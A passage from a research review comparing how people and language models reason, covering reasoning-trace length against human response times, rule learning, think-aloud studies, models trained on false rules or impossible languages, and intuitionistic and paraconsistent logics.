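|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9 |
| Six instruction-tuned models | 0.53 | 85.7 |
| Six models distilled from R1 | 0.34 | 90.0 |

The distilled models were more accurate than the instruction-tuned ones, especially on syllogisms (96% versus 84%), but the length of their traces predicted human response times less well. Although they were trained on R1's traces, the problems they wrote most about were different from R1's. Hu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning produces a human-like allocation of effort and that imitation does not transfer it.

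The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. R1's training included demonstrations between its rounds of reinforcement learning, so it is not a clear example of learning without imitation. DeepSeek-V3 and the instruction-tuned models, which do not normally write long traces, came fairly close to R1's figure. Much of the match therefore seems possible without R1's kind of training, and learning from R1's traces apparently weakened it.

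Hu and colleagues say the distilled models lengthen their answers by a fixed factor of about 2.44, whatever the problem. This cannot explain the weaker correlation, because multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same constant to every logarithm and leaves the correlation unchanged. The lengths of individual traces must have changed unevenly, which the factor doesn't show because it is calculated from average lengths, adjusted for accuracy.

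Other studies have mixed results. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested inference to the most likely explanation. People took longer on longer questions, with a correlation of 0.67, so a model could have appeared to match them just by writing more about longer questions. After the researchers controlled for question length, the amount gpt-oss-120b wrote was still clearly linked to how long people took. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between how much models wrote and how long people took on 50 invented words, although OpenAI's o4-mini did write more about the words that took people longer.

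People and models also differ in when they stop. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), people spent longer on the visual puzzles they solved than on those they failed, presumably because they gave up on some. Models produced longer reasoning traces when they failed. Letting models reason for longer does not seem to make them more or less human-like in this respect. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), changing the reasoning-effort setting left the match with human times about the same. The paper attributes the match to training.

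Critics of de Varda's study have argued that a long trace may be a performance rather than a sign of computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length tracks established measures of problem complexity, and that a trace need not be faithful to predict how much effort a problem requires from people. The reply is sound, but a correlation between trace length and human solution times cannot show that the written steps produce the answer, because an irrelevant trace, like those in the swapped iGSM demonstrations, could also grow longer with harder problems.

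### Learning a rule from examples

People and models can also be compared while they learn. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, Brown University, 2025) does this with data from an earlier experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues. In that experiment, people saw sets of one to five shapes and guessed which were "wudsy", a made-up word defined by a hidden rule. After each set, they saw the correct labels. About 22 people worked on each of 112 rules. For 34 of the rules, whether a shape was wudsy depended only on the shape itself, as in "blue or small". For the other 78, it also depended on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object".

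Loo and colleagues described the shapes in words and gave language models the same sequences. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when a learner has seen most of the evidence.

| Learner | Rules about the object alone (%) | Rules about the whole set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4 | 98.7 | 73.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9 | 78.4 |

Models and people can reach similar accuracy using different rules. Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each new set. For "not circle", it gave "triangle or rectangle", which picks out the same objects. For "circle or blue, but not both", it settled on large green or medium yellow circles, which fitted only 71% of the labels it had seen. By the end, its stated rule was equivalent to the true one for 44% of the rules about single objects and none of the rules about whole sets.

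The comparison was with a Bayesian model, which starts with built-in logical operators and weighs each possible rule by

P(rule | labels) ∝ P(labels | rule) × P(rule),

so that a rule gains probability by fitting the labels and by being likely in advance. It found 82% of the first kind of rule and 23% of the second. Nobody knows which learner's rules are more like people's, because Piantadosi and colleagues could not get usable descriptions from their participants.

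GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules about 96% of the time. Loo and colleagues infer that both came from a common internal representation. A simpler explanation may be that the model used the rule to choose the labels, since it wrote the rule first and could read it while labelling. If so, the stated rule helped produce the labels, as a useful reasoning trace would, but is weak evidence of how the model found the rule.

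To compare the course of learning, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-7B to predict the proportion of people who called each object wudsy. On new sequences, the tuned model explained 84.8% of the variation in people's responses, more than the Bayesian model did. It also reproduced many of the temporary drops in accuracy that occur when a new example contradicts the rule that seemed best so far. A copy tuned on the correct labels was more accurate but explained only 57.6% of the variation in people's responses.

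This result shows that a general-purpose network without built-in logical operators can learn to predict human learning closely. Because the close fit appeared only after training on human responses, the result does not show that the network acquired human ways of learning from its pretraining text. The tuning carried over to 20 held-out rules, which mostly recombined familiar elements. It made almost no difference on two rules that depend on whether a shape has the majority or minority colour, an idea absent from the tuning data. Gemma also stayed near chance on the rule "same color as another object", which people learned well.

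### What people and models report while solving problems

Psychologists have long studied problem solving by asking people to think aloud. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, collected 1,346 think-aloud records of people working on 30 problems that required no expertise. Ten were story problems with definite answers, ten asked for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten were open-ended cases. Fifteen language models each wrote one trace per problem, 450 in total. GPT-4.1 scored every record and trace from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present) on 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a step or recognising the limits of one's knowledge.

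Every element in the human records also appeared in the models' traces, and most were more frequent in the traces even after adjustment for length. The two main exceptions were awareness of the situation and awareness of oneself, which were more common in the human records. In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant explained in 285 words why the delay hurt. Olmo-3-7B used 744 words, went through the facts in order, and called the person with the problem "the user".

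Incorrect reasoning looked different in the two groups. The table gives average scores for selected elements, adjusted for length.

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
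| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

People who got a problem wrong were often incoherent and spent more of their time commenting on themselves, for instance saying they were bad at this type of problem. Models' incorrect traces were almost as coherent as their correct ones, so a reader would have had less warning of an error. The models checked their work much less in the incorrect traces. This may partly reflect the kind of problem, because they also checked less on the open-ended cases. On those cases, people focused slightly more on their goals and limits than they did on story problems, while models focused on them less. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learned to check from rewards for checkable answers, and so check less when there is nothing to recalculate.

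In the larger collection of about 170,000 text traces, models most often began by working forward from the given facts, but successful traces tended to begin by picking out the problem's relevant features. On the 30 shared problems, the sequences most associated with success in people and in models had five of seven elements in common.

The researchers turned successful sequences into written instructions and gave these to the models. On open-ended problems, the five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points, which suggests they could follow an order of work they did not usually choose. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers for these problems, so the instructions may partly have made the models' answers more like Claude's.

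When people reason aloud, they tend not to mention steps they have practised so often that they no longer notice them, as Li, Kargupta and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the models' apparent thoroughness may therefore reflect what people leave unsaid. Many of the models also had related training. Six of the 15 had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the two Olmo models had learned partly from its traces. The models' similar profiles may be due as much to this shared source of training data as to anything general about language models.

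Alan Schoenfeld analysed hundreds of hours of video of students and mathematicians solving problems, and divided their work into episodes such as reading, analysing, planning, exploring, carrying out a plan and verifying. He found that success depended on how people managed their knowledge as well as on how much they had. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied his categories to language models. They added a category for stating the answer and had GPT-5 label nearly 411,000 sentences that 15 models wrote while working on 100 competition problems. On a sample of about 7,000 sentences, GPT-5's labels matched human annotators' labels 86% of the time.

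| Model | Analysing (%) | Carrying out (%) | Exploring (%) | Verifying (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8 | 36.4 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.9 | 34.4 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B (no reasoning training) | 22.8 | 45.6 | 0.9 | 3.4 |

The figures are shares of the tokens each model wrote. The smallest distilled model divided its writing in much the same way as R1, despite being hundreds of times smaller. Together with the response-time study, this indicates that the students learned R1's mixture of activities but not which problems needed the most work. A student can reproduce the mixture by learning what usually comes next, but it needs some estimate of difficulty to write more on the problems that require it.

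Traces were more often correct when exploration was followed by a comment on progress or fresh analysis, and less often correct when they contained a lot of exploration. This resembles Schoenfeld's finding about people, but no people solved these 100 problems, so the comparison is indirect. Some of the resemblance also comes from the labels, because GPT-5 had to assign every sentence to one of eight categories, seven of which came from studies of people.

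Models can also divide their work in a way that bears little resemblance to what the human studies describe. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B used 56% of its tokens for verification on easy school problems and 11% on the competition problems.

### Why people and models might be alike

The most direct explanation is imitation, since models learn from text that people wrote. Imitation should lead models to share human habits that a problem does not require. The stew is a good example, because the correct answer is no harder to work out for stew than for coffee. But a model may have learned from human text only the fact that stew belongs on a stove, not a human way of reasoning. In the rule-learning study, researchers deliberately trained Gemma to imitate people's labels, which made it more like people and less accurate than training on the correct labels did.

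Other similarities may come from the problems themselves. A clerk takes longer to add six-digit numbers than two-digit ones, and so does a machine that counts beads one by one. Their times would be correlated even though their methods have little in common. This could explain much of the match between people's response times and the lengths of models' reasoning traces. Li, Kargupta and colleagues similarly suggest that the elements that predicted success in both people and models may reflect what the problems require of any reasoner.

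People and models may also share limits. A person can hold only a few results in mind at once, and a model can do only so much in one forward pass, so both benefit from writing down intermediate results. Studdiford and Lupyan propose that because the outcome of an everyday event usually depends on many particulars, comparing the whole situation with past experience may serve both people and models better than applying an abstract rule.

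These explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions about demonstrations. A similarity that comes from imitation should change when the demonstrations change, while one that comes from the task should develop even in models trained on quite different solutions. The distilled models come closest to testing this for effort, and there the demonstrations made the models less like people.

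A model could match people on every outward measure and still use a different internal procedure. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the same answer to 36 + 59 as a schoolchild and describes the same method, but it computes the sum differently. People's accounts of their own reasoning can also be unreliable. Studdiford and Lupyan describe an earlier experiment by Lupyan in which people who could state how to recognise an even number often mistook 798 for odd. Many who answered correctly still judged it "less even" than 400.

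Comparing a person's think-aloud record with a model's reasoning trace means comparing two reports, each of which may omit or misdescribe the process behind it. Psychologists have addressed this by checking what people say against an independent record of what they did. Researchers can similarly check a model's trace by changing a written step or an internal state and seeing whether the answer changes.

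### New results and new methods

Proofs of open problems rule out the simplest form of imitation, because nobody had written a complete solution for the model to copy. In November 2026, an AI system disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as the mathematician Gil Kalai reported that month. According to the conjecture, any two corners of a polyhedron, in any number of dimensions, can be connected by a path along the edges whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of faces.

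A proof of a new result may combine constructions and lemmas that specialists have used for years, just as the model trained on chains of text functions solved new four-step chains with operations it had already practised. Mathematicians can judge whether a technique is new by comparing the proof with earlier work, without knowing how the model found it. If every technique has a precedent, the model may have learned them from human proofs and combined them itself. It cannot have copied a crucial step that has no precedent, though human proofs may still have taught it how to search.

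Li, Kargupta and colleagues argue that models and people reason through fundamentally different mechanisms. They contrast another proof, produced by OpenAI in 2026 about the equations of fluid flow, with models' failures on tasks as simple as multiplication. The studies of failure they cite date from 2023 to 2025, so progress between generations of models may account for some of the gap. People's abilities are uneven too, and a mathematician who slips up in long multiplication may still have found a proof by ordinary human reasoning.

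## Models trained or tested on altered rules

Ordinary demonstrations usually follow the rule that gives correct answers, so it is hard to tell whether a model uses that rule because it is imitating them or because the task requires it. Researchers can separate the two explanations by altering the rule. For example, in base 9 each place is worth nine times the place to its right, so 7 + 5 makes one nine and three units, and 27 + 15 = 43.

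A researcher can state an altered rule in the prompt and ask a trained model to apply it. This requires no further training, but it tests whether the model can follow an instruction. To find out what demonstrations teach, the researcher has to train the model on demonstrations that follow the altered rule and see whether it applies the rule without being told.

### A false rule that competes with the true one

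The most direct training experiment is in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026). Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one.

One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the brackets to get 6x + 15 − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In one set of training data, the incorrect solutions contained random errors, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, they applied the same coherent but false rule to every problem of a given type. The rule a(b + c) = ab + c, for example, would give 2x + 5.

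Researchers usually test a model's preference by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the correct solution and to one incorrect solution. This can be misleading when errors take many forms. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and a model has learned only what the correct answer is and that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. The correct answer is ten times as probable as any single wrong answer, but the model is still as likely to give some wrong answer as the correct one.

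Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)).

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. This is the null value, the score of a model that only reproduces how often correct and incorrect solutions occur in its training data. A higher share indicates a preference for correct solutions.

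| Parameters | Random errors, usual test (%) | Random errors, share (%) | Coherent false rule, share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

The 86-million-parameter model preferred correct solutions to ones with random errors, but the rate at which it did so was only 9 points above the null, compared with 37 points above chance on the usual test. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the model had no preference for the correct solution at any size.

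The low shares for small models reflect a failure to learn the arithmetic rather than a preference for errors. Such models spread probability over wrong answers that never occurred in their training data. When Krestnikov trained models on related problems with no errors, the smallest had a share of 64.1% and the largest 99.7%, although the ideal was 100% for both. The coherent results are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When a problem's two solutions had the same length, the largest model's share was 49.3%.

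A second set of training data, in which each problem had either a correct or an incorrect solution, gave almost the same results for the largest model, whose preference for correct solutions was 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against a coherent false rule. The earlier fine-tuning experiments with random digits had left open whether a consistently applied false rwould have a different effect from random errors. It did in these models, which learned a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors but not over solutions that followed a coherent false rule.

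How often each rule occurred strongly affected the model's preference. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the coherent false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. The usual test is fair here because each problem has only one false solution.

When the largest model wrote answers to 500 test problems, it solved 52.8% of them after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the coherent rule. This gap is weaker evidence of a preference, because the correct answer can be the most probable single answer even when the wrong answers together are more probable.

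### Why the compression explanation failed

Krestnikov originally explained the preference by compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, and random errors take a lot of space to store because each must be memorised separately. A coherent false rule takes little more space than the true one. If compression explained the preference, a false system that took longer to describe should have been at a greater disadvantage.

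Two experiments at first seemed to confirm this. In one, Krestnikov increased the number of false rules for each type of problem from one to two and chose between them at random. The smallest model's score on the usual test rose from 47% to 79%, but its share hardly changed (47.9% and 47.8%). The score rose because the model had divided the same probability between two wrong answers.

In the other experiment, a false multiplication rule added an amount from a stored table, and the table grew from 1 entry to 64. The largest model's share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%, although the compression account predicted a rise. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference grows as the false system's description gets longer, and now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they established.

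The table with one entry is also the exception to the main finding, and it shows that a consistent false rule does not always do as well as the true one. Its single false rule always adds the same amount, yet the correct solution had a share of more than half, at 55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The later steps may have supported the true rule, because the false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest correct.

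Another experiment, which tested larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters) on new problems, suggests that predictability matters. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten amounts to add to the correct product. For instance, the rule might add 3 when the digit is 7, so 17 × 4 would give 71 instead of 68. A model could learn this rule and predict the false answer.

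The correct solution's share was about 5 points above the null with random errors and about 7 points below it with the learnable pattern. However, the correct solution was still more probable than the false answer the pattern selected. In the model with 474 million parameters, it had 65% of the two answers' combined probability. Its overall share fell below 50% only because the other wrong answers also had some probability, so the models may have become less sure of the correct answer without adopting the false pattern. The comparison is also less exact because the two versions used different problems.

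In all these experiments on false rules, the training data also contained the correct rule. The experiments therefore show how a model divides its probability between two rules it has seen, but not whether it could reason fluently with a false one. They do suggest that next-token training has no general tendency to filter out a consistent falsehood.

### Proofs in a stricter logic

A rule can be altered without being false. Intuitionistic logic, for example, is a well-established system that does not assume that every statement is either true or false. In *Learn from Failure*, An, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on intuitionistic proofs of about 110,000 theorems. An algorithm produced the demonstrations, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the model's steps.

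The team wanted to know whether demonstrations should include failed attempts. For example, to prove that p implies "p or q", a prover assumes p and then has to establish either p or q. A demonstration with a failed attempt shows the prover trying to establish q, failing, returning to the earlier step and establishing p. In a demonstration without one, the prover goes straight to establishing p.

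The model trained with failed attempts proved 88.7% of 1,000 theorems with longer proofs than those in training, while one trained only on successful steps proved 59.3%. Much of the difference came from the ability to return to an earlier step after an error. The second model's demonstrations had no examples of this, so its attempt at a proof ended at the first error. When a separate search program handled backtracking for models trained on successful steps, the best result was 88.4%, although it required 72% more checks by Lean.

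An and colleagues also trained a model on demonstrations that contained the failed steps but left those steps out of the loss, so the model could read them but did not learn to write them. It proved 75.6% of the theorems, so learning to write the failed steps was useful in itself. This is good evidence that demonstrations can teach a method of search, including what to do after a mistake.

The model's high score shows that it could find proofs with the permitted steps, but is much weaker evidence that it learned to reason intuitionistically. Every theorem of intuitionistic propositional logic is also a theorem of classical logic, so the test contained nothing on which the two systems disagree. It therefore didn't show whether the model would reject a classical argument that intuitionistic logic does not allow. The model had also read ordinary text in pretraining, and the team did not train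 a comparison model on classical proofs.

### Languages that no one speaks

Researchers have also trained models only on languages with altered grammar. In 2023, Noam Chomsky and others argued that language models learn "impossible" languages, which break the constraints on human languages, as easily as real ones, and that researchers can therefore learn nothing from the models about how people learn.

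Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by rewriting a collection of English text in several ways and training a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed order set by the sentence's length. Others reversed all or part of the sentence. A third group replaced verb endings with a singular or plural marker placed four words or tokens to the right, a rule that requires counting rather than recognizing phrases.

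They measured learning by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. English had the lowest perplexity in the comparisons that included it. The randomly shuffled version had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles. The reversed versions were much closer to English, and the versions with displaced markers differed very little from English.

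The models could therefore learn rules found in no human language, though somewhat less readily. Kallini and colleagues also applied activation patching to the networks trained on the three versions with markers. They replaced activity from a singular subject with activity from a plural one and checked which marker the model predicted. In all three networks, the information moved in much the same way, from the subject to the last word before the marker. The network trained on the natural position reached this solution earlier in training. A network can apparently use the same kind of mechanism for a natural rule and an unnatural one that differs only in where the marker goes.

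### The dispute over impossible languages

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, accept most of these measurements but draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that the random shuffle was hard because it had no structure to learn. The fixed shuffles were hard because each sentence length had its own order, so the model in effect had to learn many languages at once. Because several other impossible versions were almost as easy as English, they conclude that language models do not learn as people do.

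Their point about randomness is sound. A fixed, reversible rearrangement of a sentence leaves the whole sentence just as predictable to an ideal learner, because each original sentence corresponds to exactly one rearranged sentence. Any difference in perplexity must therefore come from how easily the network learns each word order. But five different words in random order can come in 120 equally likely arrangements, and no learner can predict which will appear. Higher perplexity on random shuffles is therefore guaranteed, and is not evidence of which word orders the network learns more easily.

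Hunter (2025) makes a different objection in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*. Linguists care most about the asymmetry between rules that count words and rules that refer to phrases, and Hunter argues that a confound in the most important comparison makes Kallini et al.'s conclusion unwarranted.

Results from other languages conflict. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on the same content in 12 languages and on altered versions of each. Nearly every real language had a lower perplexity than its own altered versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, which was about as hard as Italian with each pair of neighbouring tokens swapped. But perplexity did not separate real languages from impossible ones in general, since Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had a higher perplexity than English shuffled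 within groups of three tokens.

In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) tested GPT-2 on nine languages and six alterations of each. It learned the real language more easily in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give, and many of the learning curves were almost identical. They divided text into tokens differently and used different training settings, which might explain the disagreement, but they argue that a real preference should survive such changes. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found that natural language was easier to learn than reversed text, with a final loss of 0.83 compared with 1.81. This result comes from only one model trained on each version, so chance could have affected it.

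Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harder to learn. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model learns separately from how quickly. They built artificial languages by interleaving several independent sequences, like mixing the lines of several conversations. In the hardest version, the eight symbols before a given symbol gave no information about it, so the model had to look further back. GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible loss on every version, but it took longer when the useful information was further away. A model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides learned the interleaved languages as easily as the ordinary ones, so the delay may come from predicting text in one direction.

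Larger models learn most altered versions of English with little loss of performance. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes on altered English and calculated how much higher their perplexity was on the altered text than on the matching unaltered text.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (%) | Llama 3.2, 3 billion (%) | Qwen2.5, 14 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
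| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 39.3 |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 17.0 |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Marker moved four words | 32.9 | 13.2 | 1.2 |

Jia and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to scale, which they think lets models rely more on meaning than on grammar. Their figures support this only partly. The Qwen model with half a billion parameters already had a gap of just 2.2% for displaced markers, and the gap for fixed shuffles stayed at about 22% from half a billion parameters to 7 billion. The Llama and Qwen models had also been trained on a huge amount of ordinary text before they were trained on the altered versions. They may have learned to translate altered English into ordinary English, which is easier than learning a new system from scratch.

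In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who both worked on the original experiments, reply to their critics. They say that language models do not replace linguistic theories, and suggest studying which languages the models learn well to find out about their built-in preferences. The evidence already supports the conclusion that training text can teach a network rules no human teacher would use, but that the network's design affects how quickly it learns them, and perhaps how well. However, all these experiments measured word prediction. An inference rule may be easier or harder to alter than a word order, because many later steps can depend on it.

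### New rules in the prompt

Tests that state the altered rule need no training, and researchers have used them on much more capable models. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared models' performance on familiar tasks and on counterfactual versions, in which some usual assumption no longer held. Models usually did better than chance on the altered versions but substantially worse than on the originals. In a separate check, GPT-4 usually understood the altered condition, so misunderstanding the instructions does not explain most of its errors. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), results on 11 such tasks suggest that models have some abstract ability but often rely on narrow procedures that do not transfer well.

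*KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 125 rules meant to be independent of their prior knowledge, with ten questions for each rule. The rules define new arithmetic operators, modified logical systems, ciphers, puzzles and fictional worlds. The table shows accuracy for three leading models of the time.

| Type of rule | o1-preview (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
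| Arithmetic operators | 88.8 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Logic | 63.2 | 67.2 | 52.4 |
| Ciphers | 82.8 | 33.2 | 42.8 |
| Puzzles | 36.8 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| Fictional worlds | 92.8 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| All | 72.9 | 59.0 | 58.0 |

The models easily answered questions about fictional worlds, even though the correct answers differed from those in real life. They did much worse on ciphers and puzzles, which require many exact steps. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write long traces, did far better on ciphers than the other two models but no better than Claude on logic. Long procedures may thus have been harder for the models than unfamiliar rules.

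These low scores from 2023 and 2024 are no guide to what current models can do, because several generations of stronger models have appeared since. Futrell and Mahowald give a small, more recent example. An earlier paper had asked models to pretend that "glart" could mean both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing, then asked whether a sentence made only of forms of that word was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added that the answer depended on how the invented verb treats its subject and object. The example shows a model working out the consequences of an invented definition, though Futrell and Mahowald do not recommend judging a model by one prompt.

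Joishy (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 models on six sets of reasoning problems and found another content effect. Accuracy was on average 14% lower when the premises contradicted ordinary knowledge. Joishy suggests that the models' logic is intact but that they handle the conflict badly. Joishy proposes having the model point out any such conflict before it starts to reason, and reports that this makes models more reliable.

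Open-ended questions are also difficult because a model has to keep to an altered premise through a long chain of consequences. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote 220 "what if" questions about science, society or both, and converted each answer into a diagram of causes and effects. They found that even fluent answers could have gaps in the causal chain or drift from the premise. A model can therefore accept a new rule at first and later return to the assumptions it learned in training.

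### Following a rule and having learned it

When a rule is stated in the input, a model can refer back to it at every step, and its parameters do not change. The model may also get the answer by its usual method. Asked for 27 + 15 in base 9, it could convert the numbers to 25 and 14, add them in base 10 to get 39, and convert the total back to 43. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months in a similar way. A model that has only learned to add in base 10 could therefore still give a correct answer in base 9.

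A model that has learned an altered rule should apply it even when the prompt doesn't mention it. To test this, a researcher could train a model only on base-9 sums, then ask for 27 + 15 without specifying the base. The answer 43 would show that base 9 had become the model's default. A model that had only been following an instruction to use base 9 would answer 42.

A model that wrongly gives 42 after an explanation of base 9 may be unable to carry out the new procedure, or it may be able to but fall back on a familiar one. Asking it to restate the rule before each step would help distinguish these causes, because a reminder should reduce lapses into habit but do little for a model that cannot do the calculation.

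Fine-tuning does not fully remove the ambiguity, because a pretrained model may keep the old rule alongside the new one. In the self-play experiments, the models with planted misreadings followed them in most attempts, but some later recovered much of the correct reading. Training from scratch on only the altered rule leaves less ambiguity. The networks trained on reversed or shuffled English never saw ordinary English, but they learned an altered grammar rather than an altered way of drawing conclusions.

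## What a model trained on a different logic would show

Logicians have developed several systems of inference that differ on which arguments are valid. A program can generate demonstrations in any of them, so a researcher could train a model on one system without showing it any ordinary arguments, then test how it reasons about arguments it hasn't seen.

### Three logics and four patterns

In *classical logic*, the system in most textbooks, every statement is either true or false and never both. An argument is valid if no assignment of truth and falsity makes all its premises true and its conclusion false.

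*Intuitionistic logic*, which grew out of the work of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, replaces truth with proof. To establish "p or q", one must prove p or prove q. To establish "not p", one must show that p leads to a contradiction. There is no guarantee that one can either prove a given statement or show that it leads to a contradiction, so "p or not p" is not a law of this logic.

A well-known classical proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Either √2 to the power √2 is rational, and is itself an example, or it is irrational, and raising it to the power √2 gives 2. An intuitionist rejects this proof because it doesn't establish which case holds, but accepts other proofs of the same result that give a specific pair of numbers.

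The philosopher Graham Priest's *Logic of Paradox* (LP), published in 1979, allows a statement to be both true and false. An example is "This sentence is false", which seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true. LP ranks three values from lowest to highest: false, both, true. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" swaps true and false but leaves "both" unchanged. An argument is invalid if some assignment of values makes its conclusion simply false while every premise is true or both.

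The table shows which of four patterns are valid in each logic.

| Pattern | Classical | Intuitionistic | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p or not p", from no premises | Yes | No | Yes |
| From "not not p" to p | Yes | No | Yes |
| From p and "not p" to anything | Yes | Yes | No |
| From "p or q" and "not p" to q | Yes | Yes | No |

Logicians call the third pattern *explosion* and the fourth *disjunctive syllogism*. Explosion can be derived using disjunctive syllogism. Suppose a door is both open and not open. Since it is open, the door is open or the moon is made of cheese. But the door is not open, so by disjunctive syllogism the moon is made of cheese. Disjunctive syllogism is invalid in LP, which blocks this argument. If p has the value both and q is false, the premises "p or q" and "not p" each have the value both, but the conclusion q is false.

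A contradiction in LP therefore does not make every other statement provable. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) used another logic with this property to examine 940 statements about medicines. They found 92 contradictions, including one from an inference that opioids are not addictive, but these did not make the whole collection useless. A language model judged individual statements and a separate program applied the logic, so the model did not have to learn it.

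### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to have trained matched language models on different logics and compared how they reason. The nearest is probably *THEIA* (Li, 2026), which trained small networks on Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic. Kleene's tables for "and", "or" and "not" match LP's, but his third value means "unknown". In all five training runs, a network with 2.75 million parameters learned all 39 table entries with over 99% accuracy, and suitably trained transformers learned them too.

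LP's tables can therefore be learned from examples. But Kleene's logic and LP count different arguments as valid, because a valid argument in Kleene's logic must preserve truth, whereas LP also accepts the value "both". Li tested the values of expressions, not the validity of arguments, so the task did not require the networks to follow one logic rather than the other.

Purgał and Kaliszyk (2022), in *Adversarial Learning to Reason in an Arbitrary Logic*, trained networks separately on intuitionistic, classical, modal and linear logic. One player built a provable statement and the other tried to prove it. However, a program applied the rules of inference, and a player that chose a rule that did not fit lost at once. The networks learned which rule to try next, but they could not learn an invalid rule.

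In an earlier experiment, *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020) trained a language model on rules written in English that followed the conventions of logic programming, including an unusual kind of negation in which "not p" holds if p cannot be derived. The model reached 99% accuracy, and up to 95% on problems that needed more steps than any in training. It had already learned from ordinary text, and the experiment included no matching model trained on classical negation.

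*Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) stated the logic in the prompt and gave the models no further training. It tested them on pairs of problems about necessity and possibility. The problems in each pair had the same premises and conclusion but different rules about which possible situations to consider, so the conclusion followed in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged both correctly in 4.4% of pairs when it answered directly and in 88.1% when it reasoned first. Even then, a derivation could rely on a property that the prompt had not granted. When the prompt stated no rule, the models' answers fitted familiar logics, though not all models fitted the same one.

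### Training four matched models

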